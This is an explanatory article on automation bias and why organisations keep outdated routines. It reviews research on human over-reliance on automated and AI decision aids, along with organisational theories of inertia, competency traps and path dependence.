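# Automation bias and the persistence of outdated organisational routines

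## What automation bias and organisational inertia are

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information. Organisational inertia is an organisation's slowness or failure to change its routines when conditions change. Psychologists and engineers have studied automation bias since the 1990s, chiefly in aviation, medicine and the military. Research on inertia is older and comes mostly from historians, economists and management scholars. Both subjects concern people who keep relying on a machine or a procedure when the facts in front of them give good reason to stop.

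### Automation bias and related terms

A decision aid is any system that gives a person an alert, score, classification or recommendation to act on. Many pharmacies use one that checks each new prescription against the patient's other drugs. Suppose it warns of a dangerous interaction with a blood thinner, and the pharmacist refuses to fill the prescription even though the patient's record shows that she has stopped taking the blood thinner. The pharmacist has made a commission error, which means acting on automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The pharmacist would make one by dispensing two drugs that interact badly because no alert appeared, even though the record lists both.

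The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research in the 1990s by two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for automation to reduce human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the work, Skitka described the concern that aids that remove some human errors may create new ones. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots flying highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called the bias "recently documented". They defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). This definition includes a cause, which is that people are saving effort. Later definitions often describe the behaviour without specifying a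 cause.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, whether or not anything goes wrong. A pharmacist who no longer opens patients' records after a year of accurate alerts is complacent even on days when every alert is correct. Checking rarely is reasonable when a system seldom errs and its mistakes matter little, as with a good spelling checker used on letters to friends.

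Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A driver over-relies on a navigation app by following it into a closed road, and under-relies on it by ignoring a detour that would have saved half an hour. Over-reliance is broader than automation bias because it includes cases where the driver could not have known that the road was closed. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that studies which trace automation bias to excessive trust rarely mention algorithm aversion. Yet research since 2015 has documented people abandoning algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperformed human judgement. Showing that people trust machines too much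 therefore requires counting both kinds of mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, presents evidence that automation bias also affects AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. In one cited experiment, 2,784 participants completed an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI.

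### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an automated system can be rational, particularly where the system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. They count deference as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible in practice, meaning that a person with the training the role requires, making a proper effort, could have recognised that it contradicted the system. A warning four screens deep, which an overloaded nurse has seconds to find, does not meet this condition. On this ground they dispute that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets, is an example of automation bias. To the extent that analysts had no time to verify a name, Jovchevski and colleagues see wrongful use of the system rather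 than biased judgement.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when the person has taken it in but follows the machine anyway. They illustrate weak bias with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this failure to check as negligence, close to complacency.

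Jovchevski and colleagues take their example of strong bias from a pathology study in which 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as automation bias.

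Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however confident the user feels. By that standard, the pathologists may have trusted a good instrument too much even if they were merely unsure of themselves. The paper gives the example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, then defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant high-risk, despite knowing that its data underrepresent people with that kind of income. It also cites a 2024 trust game in which players first judged for themselves whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

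The reply works for the loan officer, who knows of a specific weakness that bears on the case. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because the reported counts distinguish the 29 good changes of mind from the 38 bad ones only by their outcomes. A person who sensibly follows a good but imperfect instrument will sometimes be wrong as a result.

Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong automation bias partly because it undermines autonomy, not only because it leads to wrong answers. They describe a radiologist who sees irregular, spiky edges on a lung nodule, knows the patient's smoking history, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but still discharges the patient because the system classified it as benign. She is acting against her own belief. They concede that this argument applies only to a confident radiologist, since one who sincerely thinks the system's judgement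 is better than hers is being consistent when she defers to it. But if she keeps giving up correct judgements and never lowers her trust as the system's errors accumulate, she has stopped revising her beliefs in light of evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues also blame the workplace. Staff who must write a lengthy justification each time they depart from a recommendation may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

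The other objection concerns human oversight, which relies on a person to catch and correct a system's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in decisions with grave consequences, the person has a duty to weigh the reasons in the particular case and to answer for the result. Someone who goes against the evidence because the system is usually reliable has given no reason specific to the patient. They find an error of this kind morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system that people had openly put in charge. The strength of this objection depends on the overseer's job. If the job is only to catch errors, the error rates determine whether deferring was a mistake. If the job is to take responsibility, a person who simply approves a recommendation that goes against the evidence has failed at it, even when the system turns out to be right.

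### Routines and inertia

Organisation researchers usually define routines as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors", the wording on Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines* website. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, gives hiring, setting prices and collecting refuse as examples and lists four features of a routine. It is directed at a task, its steps come in a characteristic order, it recurs often enough for people to become familiar with it, and managers or staff try to regulate it, for instance with written procedures. The written procedure is separate from the routine, so an organisation can rewrite its manual while its staff carry on as before.

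In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) argued that routines are a source of change as well as stability, challenging the older view that they create inertia. People vary a routine each time they carry it out, and some of the variations become part of it. Feldman and colleagues hold that routines are only rarely "dead or mindless". Repetition alone is therefore not enough to establish that an organisation is inert, and inertia has to be demonstrated case by case.

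A story told by the historian Elting Morison (1950) illustrates a routine that outlived its purpose. By his account, after the fall of France in 1940 the British army hitched old field guns, from a line dating back to the Boer War, to trucks and used them for coastal defence. An expert called in to speed up the firing filmed a crew of five and noticed that two of the men stopped work and stood at attention for three seconds just before each shot. Nobody could explain this until an old artillery colonel watched the film and said, "They are holding the horses." Morison heard the story second-hand and told it "true or not", so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence of how common such cases are. This kind of inertia, which keeps a practice going too long, differs from normalisation of deviance, in which a sound practice erodes because people gradually accept departures from it when nothing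 bad has followed so far.

The gun crew's routine and the pharmacist's trust in the alerts were both justified by a condition that no longer holds. The drill made sense while horses pulled the gun. Trust in the pharmacy's alerts makes sense while someone keeps the drug database current, but it can easily continue after the updates stop. The parallel is limited because people sometimes trust a machine before it has proved reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which most participants expected at the outset that an automated aid would do much better than a human one.

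Automation bias is a fault in one person's judgement that an experimenter can observe in an afternoon, whereas an outdated routine is a pattern that many people share. The gun crew's drill could continue even if none of the five men believed the horses were still there, and it would have continued with five new men if they had learned the same steps.

Some cases that look like automation bias are really organisational inertia. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools, which predict a person's future behaviour, were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use the tools because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, since it stems from institutional incentives. Training those judges to be more sceptical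 would achieve little because they already doubted the tools.

### When an error counts as bias and a routine as outdated

People also make mistakes without automation, so automation bias has to be measured against how the same people would perform unaided. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With that checklist, 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist. The effect of the automation is the difference of 50 percentage points. Such a comparison can use different groups of people if they are comparable and chance decides who works with the aid.

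Comparing people with and without an aid works well for omission errors, because a researcher can present identical events to both groups. Commission errors are harder to compare. Skitka points out that people without an aid have no automated advice to follow, so the researcher has to find out how often they take the same wrong action for other reasons. The comparison should also include occasions when the aid is right. In an experiment that Skitka reports, people with an aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without one did, but still scored higher overall.

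A routine counts as outdated only if a better option was available at the time. Morison's main example, naval gunnery, shows how to apply this test. Before 1898, a gunner set the barrel's elevation for the range and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. That year Percy Scott, a British captain, changed the gearing so that the gunner could keep the gun on the target throughout the roll, and remounted the telescope so that the recoil no longer drove it into the gunner's eye. Accuracy improved greatly. In 1899, five American ships fired for a total of 25 minutes at a hulk 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, a single gunner scored 15 hits in one minute at the same range.

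William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in 1900 and reported on it repeatedly to Washington. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance eventually answered that the method was impossible, although Scott's ships and some American ones were already using it. The bureau cited experiments in which five men could not move a gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds, but it had run them on solid ground, without the ship's motion that helps the gunner at sea.

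The old drill was therefore outdated by the time of that answer. It was not yet outdated in 1895, because although ships already carried the rifled gun, the elevating gear and the telescope, nobody had combined them. A fair test of whether a routine is outdated also accounts for the work of replacing it. In this case, most American guns needed modified gear before their crews could train.

### Kinds of evidence

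Five kinds of study bear on the two tendencies, and they fail in different ways.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Whether an aid or an established routine causes errors, by comparison with a control group | Participants are often students with little at stake, and the aid usually errs more often than a working system would |
| Field data on people using automated systems | What trained people do in their own jobs | Researchers seldom know what the same people would have decided unaided |
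| Field studies of organisations | How a routine persists or changes over years | Cases are few, researchers often pick them because the organisation failed, and the better option looks clearer afterwards |
| Accident and incident investigations | How a particular failure unfolded, step by step | Investigators start from a bad outcome and rarely see the occasions when the same conduct did no harm |
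| Trials of countermeasures | Whether a change in design, training or procedure reduces errors | Most trials are short, and a measure that lowers over-reliance can raise under-reliance without anyone counting it |

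## Theories of why people defer to automated systems

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for automation bias. People may be saving effort, attending to something else, trusting the machine more than it deserves, losing the ability to check it, or feeling that it shares responsibility for the result. Several of these can apply to one person at once, but they call for different remedies, so it matters which contributes most in a given case.

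### Saving effort

Mosier and Skitka base their explanation on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people avoid mental work when an easier method seems good enough. A pilot without an automated aid judges whether an engine is on fire by comparing several instruments, none of which is conclusive alone. An automated warning is a single cue that is easy to read and nearly always right, so after enough correct warnings the pilot treats it as sufficient and looks at the other instruments less. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on reliance, cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which highly reliable systems appeared to strengthen the impression that other cues were redundant. If the system has warned of every fire so far, the pilot also comes to assume that no warning means no fire, so the explanation covers omission errors as well as commission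 errors.

A shortcut can also bias a person's search for evidence without ending it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, link automation bias to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In one of the studies, by Agudo and colleagues, people assessed a defendant's guilt with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, those who saw it before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it. People who see the advice first may still look at plenty of evidence, but mostly to find support for that advice.

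If people defer to automated systems to save effort, they should check less when checking takes more work or when the display makes it easy to decide without checking. Kupfer and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Some saw a single matching score, while others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. People with the single score checked less, as the theory predicts, but their decisions were not significantly worse.

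### What a check is worth

Suppose that software reads the amounts on scanned invoices and gets 5% of them wrong. A clerk needs one minute to check an invoice and catches 80% of the errors. Each error that gets through takes the firm 20 minutes to fix. A check therefore saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes, so skipping it is reasonable. In general, a check saves more time than it takes when p × d × L is greater than 1, where p is the error rate, d is the share of errors that a check catches, and L is the time needed to fix an error divided by the time needed for a check. With these values of d and L, checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 6.25%.

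Now suppose a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the error rate rises to 20%. Each minute of checking would save 3.2 minutes. But a clerk who has stopped checking gets no sign of the change, because the column of figures looks as tidy as before. The low error rate has become a lapsed assumption, a condition that once justified trust in a system or routine but no longer holds.

The simple calculation leaves out what the clerk learns about the system by checking. Continuing to check ten invoices in every hundred wastes a net 2 minutes per hundred while the error rate is 5%. The ten checks find 0.4 errors on average at that rate, and 1.6 at an error rate of 20%. The clerk would need a few hundred invoices to tell that difference from chance, but from then on every check would save a net 2.2 minutes. Occasional checking can therefore be worthwhile even when each check, considered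 alone, takes more time than it saves.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain deference to automated systems mainly in terms of attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. A pilot who stops steering will soon notice the result, whereas an automated engine monitor usually works without intervention. The pilot therefore pays more attention to steering and looks at the engine display less often, or looks at it without taking in what it shows.

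This account predicts that people will notice failures if they have nothing else to do. Lee and See report a 1989 experiment in which operators whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all the failures. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people several tasks alongside a highly reliable system in 1993, they detected fewer failures. The researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare faults, which addressed possible objections that the participants were inexperienced or the faults unrealistically frequent. In a related flight simulation, the system returned engine monitoring to the participants for 10 minutes, and they were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards.

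Competition between tasks cannot be the whole cause of automation bias, because people with only one task also show it. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found this and concluded that the bias depends more on mental load than on the number of tasks. Verifying a single recommendation can use up a person's attention. The attention theory and the effort theory are then hard to separate, because people would also like to avoid a check that needs a lot of concentration.

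### Trust out of line with reliability

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. What people learn about a machine shapes their beliefs about it, those beliefs shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can still affect whether they act on that intention. Over-reliance is likely when trust exceeds the machine's capability, and under-reliance is likely when trust falls short of it.

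Trust can also fail to reflect differences in capability. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a user trusts a classifier that is 70% accurate almost as much as one that is 95% accurate. It lacks specificity if the user trusts all of a system's functions equally although one is much weaker, or keeps trusting the system in conditions where it performs badly. For example, a driver may trust a lane-keeping system the right amount on average but too much in snow.

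The most important part of the theory for automation bias is a feedback loop. People monitor a system less often when they trust it highly, so they can miss its occasional faults and come to trust it more. Distrust also sustains itself, because someone who never uses a machine gets little evidence that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that a slight difference in initial trust could lead one operator to leave the automation on and another to work by hand, and that their opinions of it would then differ even more.

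Trust also takes time to adjust. Experiments by Lee and Moray showed that a fault reduces trust most at first and has a fading effect afterwards, a pattern that a first-order differential equation can describe. The simplest equation of this type is dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, where T is trust, P is the machine's performance as the operator observes it, measured on the same scale, and τ sets how slowly trust adjusts. Lee and Moray's own model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. For the clerk who has stopped checking invoices, P stays the same while the software gets worse, so the equation predicts no loss of trust.

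Misplaced trust alone does not explain why people defer to automated systems. The most trusting people do not consistently miss the most failures, and correcting people's trust does not consistently correct their behaviour. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency. When the system's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs further study.

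The studies in Romeo and Conti's review, which had 19,774 participants in total, also suggest that over-trust is not the only cause. Trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance among the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but still relied on it. In the trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, people who trusted the adviser more during the game followed more of its advice, but people who were more trusting in general followed less. Tatasciore and Loft gave students feedback meant to match their trust to an automated adviser's reliability, but it did not help them. Romeo and Conti conclude that trust is central to automation bias but does not fully explain it. They also cite Alami and colleagues, who treat some over-reliance as a way to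 reduce mental load.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch name. Over-trust in algorithms should make people accept a low score whoever it concerns, but these participants accepted the advice more readily when it agreed with a stereotype.

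The review cannot establish how much each cause contributes, because its studies measured deference differently. Some counted how often people agreed with wrong advice, some counted how often they switched to the AI's answer, and others estimated how much weight they gave the AI's advice. Romeo and Conti also use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so the review may group studies of people who never checked the advice with studies of people who checked it and deferred anyway.

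### Losing the ability to check

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raises a different problem, that automation can erode the abilities a person needs to supervise it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about process industries, where operators keep variables such as temperature and pressure at their targets. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so after a long spell of watching a computer do the job, a formerly expert operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

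Knowledge of a process also fades when people seldom use it, and they learn much of it by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such preparation.

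Monitoring an automated system does not make up for the lost practice. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

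Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person who supervises it has no good way of telling whether a surprising decision is a mistake. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". By Jovchevski and colleagues' test, such a person does not show automation bias, because the contrary evidence is not accessible in practice. Bainbridge's account therefore also explains failures of human oversight that involve no bias.

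The theory that operators defer because they lose manual skills predicts that supervision will get worse as people spend longer with a system. It also predicts that the most reliable systems will need the most investment in training, because they give operators the least practice. Bainbridge warned that automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The longer a return to manual work is put off, the harder it becomes, much as an organisation in a competency trap keeps using an inferior practice because it has the most experience with it.

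Professional experience was the most protective factor in Romeo and Conti's review, which fits the idea that people need knowledge to check automated advice. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and physicians, and those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice about wounds. Experience gave only partial protection in a mammography study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. Wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Showing that experts lose their skill requires measurements of the same people over time, such as those from doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, rather than comparisons of novices with experts.

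### Responsibility shared with the machine

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The last of the five explanations is that people do the same when they share a task with a machine. A nurse who thinks of an alarm system as a colleague may feel that catching problems is partly the system's job, and so look less carefully. If this explanation is right, a human second checker should reduce people's effort at least as much as an automated one, and making people personally answerable should restore it.

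The evidence that people defer to machines to shed responsibility is weak. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed operator, but no more likely to delegate to the machine. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they work with a machine, which is the reverse of what the theory requires. The experiment did not settle the matter, because the researchers inferred how people felt about responsibility rather than measuring it.

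In the dashboard experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants checked more when warned that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, and note that Lyell and Coiera reached a similar view. But an instruction in a small experiment is a mild form of accountability compared with the prospect of a lawsuit. Real consequences can also make people defer more. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment tools to protect themselves may have followed the tools because they felt fully responsible.

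### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things that people can measure. They add that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people easily apply it to situations it does not fit. The explanation may also be circular, as when investigators attribute a crew's failure to notice a fault to complacency, and their only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the fault. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather have researchers describe what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

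Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, object on more technical grounds. Nobody can watch everything, so even the best pattern of checks will miss some failures. Showing that an operator was complacent therefore requires working out the optimal rate of checking and showing that the operator checked less often than that. In the invoice example, a clerk who checks nothing at an error rate of 5% misses every error, yet has made no mistake according to the simple calculation. Lee and See report that Moray calls monitoring "eutactic" when it balances the time and effort of looking against the probability of failure. They offer this as an alternative to excessive trust in explaining why people with several tasks miss failures.

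This standard is sound, and the definition of complacency in terms of reliability and stakes already includes it, but it is harder to apply. The optimal rate of checking depends on whose time is counted and on the error rate, which can change and which the operator may not know. If the clerk spends the minute checking and another department spends the 20 minutes fixing a missed error, checking never saves the clerk time, even at an error rate of 20%. Management might call this complacency when the fault lies in how the firm divides the work.

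Parasuraman and colleagues answered the charge of using folk models by pointing to a large body of experiments on trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). They argued that researchers can define these concepts through measurement. This reply supports complacency only indirectly, because complacency is not one of the three concepts. Parasuraman and Manzey answer more directly by tying complacency to competition from other tasks, a condition that researchers can remove in an experiment. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* goes further, with a computer simulation precise enough to fail a test. The simulation reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of system reliability, task complexity and periodically handing control back. Its developers acknowledge, however, that the experimental findings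 had until then lacked a strong psychological theory.

The objections are most damaging when someone uses complacency to explain a single accident in which nobody recorded how often the crew checked the instruments. They are much weaker against experiments in which the researcher records every check, sets the automation's failure rate, and can therefore calculate in advance how much checking would be sensible.

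### Telling the explanations apart

Switching the machine off is one of the clearest tests. If people who have used it for months do worse unaided than they did before it arrived, they have lost skill, which none of the other four explanations predicts. Taking away a person's other tasks tests the role of attention, as long as each check still takes as much effort as before. Moving the contrary evidence next to the machine's output is less informative because it saves both effort and attention.

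Trust and effort are harder to separate because a higher error rate both lowers the trust a machine deserves and raises the value of checking it. An experimenter can separate them by keeping the error rate fixed and changing only how long a check takes. If people check less when checks take longer, their opinion of the machine's reliability need not have changed. To test shared responsibility, the experimenter can replace the machine with a human partner who makes the same errors, and compare how often participants check each.

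The likely explanation also depends on whether people had taken in the contrary evidence before they deferred. Someone who never opened the patient's record may have been saving effort or attending to something else. The pathologists who gave up their own correct estimates for the AI's had already done the work, so it is more likely that they trusted the AI's estimate over their own or found it easier to defend.

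## Theories of why organisations keep outdated routines

An outdated procedure can outlast everyone who designed it, so theories about one person's attention or trust cannot fully explain why it persists. Organisation theorists look instead at how groups store knowledge, settle conflicts and copy one another. In several of their theories, outdated routines can persist even when nobody makes a mistake.

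### Stored skill and settled disputes

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to a person's skills. They also described routines as the firm's memory and genes, because they carry information from one period to the next. In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) argues that a routine is therefore a capacity rather than a behaviour. If everyone in a firm works from nine to five, its routines still exist overnight, when nobody is performing them. By the same reasoning, an organisation that stops a practice may still have the routine, and the right cue can trigger it again.

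An organisation's capacity to perform a routine rests on individual habits, with each person's action prompting the next person's. Anyone who changes a step alone therefore disrupts the rest. Hodgson draws on the psychological concept of procedural memory, which Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan applied to routines in card-game experiments. Such memory fades slowly, but it is hard to put into words or adapt to new circumstances.

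*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations learn, adds that routines preserve the lessons an organisation drew from its past but not the events behind them. This would explain how Morison's gun crew could keep up a drill without knowing what it was for.

Nelson and Winter also saw a routine as a truce between people with conflicting interests. Suppose a firm's finance department must approve every purchase above £500, a limit that managers chose twenty years ago when few purchases exceeded it. Most now do, and the approvals cause long delays. Raising the limit would reduce the finance department's influence and leave buyers solely responsible for bad purchases. Both sides may prefer the delays to reopening an argument over the limit. Retraining, which helps when staff lack skill in a new procedure, would not remove the finance department's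 reason to resist the change.

### Selection for reliability

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that competition favours rigid organisations. Customers, investors and regulators want an organisation to perform reliably and to account for what it does. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a care provider, which must show that its doctors followed accepted treatments. To meet such demands, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure day after day by standardising its routines and formalising its goals. This makes its core features hard to change, and attempts to change them raise the risk of failure.

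A made-up example shows how selection can favour rigid firms. Suppose there are 100 rigid firms and 100 flexible ones. Each year 2% of the rigid firms fail, compared with 6% of the flexible ones, which fail more often because reorganising is dangerous. After 20 years, about 67 rigid firms and 29 flexible ones remain. The rigid share has risen from 50% to 70%, although no firm has become more rigid.

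In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) show from formal assumptions that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly when an organisation's design is intricate, and when its structure is opaque, so that people cannot easily foresee the effects of a change.

The theory explains why surviving organisations tend to be rigid, but not why one of them keeps a particular outdated form or drill. It applies more to core features, such as an organisation's goals and lines of authority, than to minor procedures. It also assumes that reorganising is more dangerous than staying the same. If conditions change so much that the unchanged firms fail at 10% a year, selection favours the flexible ones.

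### Competency traps

Organisations get better at what they do often. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War, when the labour cost of each airframe fell as manufacturers built more. This cost is roughly C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>1</sub>n<sup>−a</sup>, where C<sub>n</sub> is the labour cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant that sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the labour cost of an airframe by about a fifth.

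Such learning can also hold an organisation back. In a competency trap, an organisation gets good results with an inferior procedure and keeps using it, so it gains too little experience with a better one to make that one rewarding. For illustration, an old practice might yield 8 per period, while a new one yields 6 the first time, gains 1 with each use and levels off at 12.

| Use of the new practice | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
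|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of the new practice | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Yield of the old practice | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total gain from switching so far | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

A manager who compares only the next period's yields, 8 from the old practice and 6 from the new one, keeps the old practice. Nobody then practises the new method, so the comparison stays the same and the manager never switches. Switching would make up its early losses by the fifth use and produce 4 more than the old practice in every period from the seventh. A single trial would not change the manager's mind, because the new practice would then yield 7, and it would take three uses before its next yield exceeded 8.

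The manager would need little foresight to abandon the outdated routine, because comparing totals over six periods is enough to show that switching is better. Switching is worthwhile even for a manager so impatient that each period counts only 70% as much as the one before.

Levitt and March argue that an organisation is unlikely to stay with an inferior procedure if the alternative has much greater potential. They add that fast learning within a new routine reduces the risk of a trap. If the new practice gained 3 with each use, a single trial would convince the short-sighted manager, because the next comparison would be 8 for the old practice against 9 for the new one. Fast learning about which routine to use increases that risk, because the organisation may settle on whatever does best at first. However, March (1991) points out in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*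 that time spent experimenting with new alternatives slows the improvement of existing skills.

Experience can mislead an organisation even when no better method is apparent. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people are convinced that they have learned what works but have misjudged how actions affect results. In very good times almost any routine leads to success, so the organisation credits whichever one it happens to follow. Failure does not reliably correct the error, because supporters of a policy tend to conclude that the organisation has not pursued it vigorously enough.

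### Procedures kept for legitimacy

A procedure may also persist because outsiders expect it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures to look legitimate rather than to work better. Legitimacy brings in customers, staff and money. They also observed that organisations often keep such procedures separate from their actual work, so an outdated rule may create little more than paperwork.

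Vermeulen (2018), in *A basic theory of inheritance*, gives the example of suppliers that obtain certification under ISO 9000, a set of quality-management standards, because large buyers require it. A supplier may do this without believing that certification makes it more efficient. Showing its managers that the procedure is inefficient would then change nothing, as they may already know this and would still need the certification until the buyers stopped requiring it.

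Whether such a procedure is outdated depends on whose interests count. Vermeulen does not call a practice bad if it makes a firm less efficient but helps it survive, although the firm's customers might, since they pay for the extra work.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is a process in which early choices reinforce themselves until alternatives become hard to adopt. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, complain that management scholars mostly use the term as a metaphor for the influence of the past. That usage explains very little, since the past influences every organisation. Sydow and colleagues propose a narrower theory with three phases.

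In the preformation phase, an organisation has a wide range of options, though its existing rules and culture already limit them somewhat. Suppose a hospital could record drug orders in several ways, and one ward picks a paper form that its head nurse knows from a previous job. Nobody could predict at this point that the form would matter. The formation phase begins at a critical juncture, when the choice starts to reinforce itself. Sydow and colleagues describe four mechanisms that can drive this, and all of them could operate in the hospital:

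- **Coordination effects:** the more wards use the form, the easier it is for staff to work together across wards.
- **Complementarity effects:** the pharmacy and the billing office design their own procedures to fit the form, so the combination works better than its parts would separately.
- **Learning effects:** nurses fill in the form faster and with fewer errors as they gain practice.
- **Adaptive expectations:** new wards choose the form because they expect other wards to choose it and want to be on the winning side.

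In the lock-in phase, the hospital keeps using the form even when a better system is available. A ward that switched alone would lose the benefits of all four mechanisms. Sydow and colleagues think that organisations keep some freedom at this stage, whereas a whole market might lose all of it when it settles on a technical standard. They compare lock-in to a corridor, in which staff can vary how they carry out the routine but not its underlying pattern.

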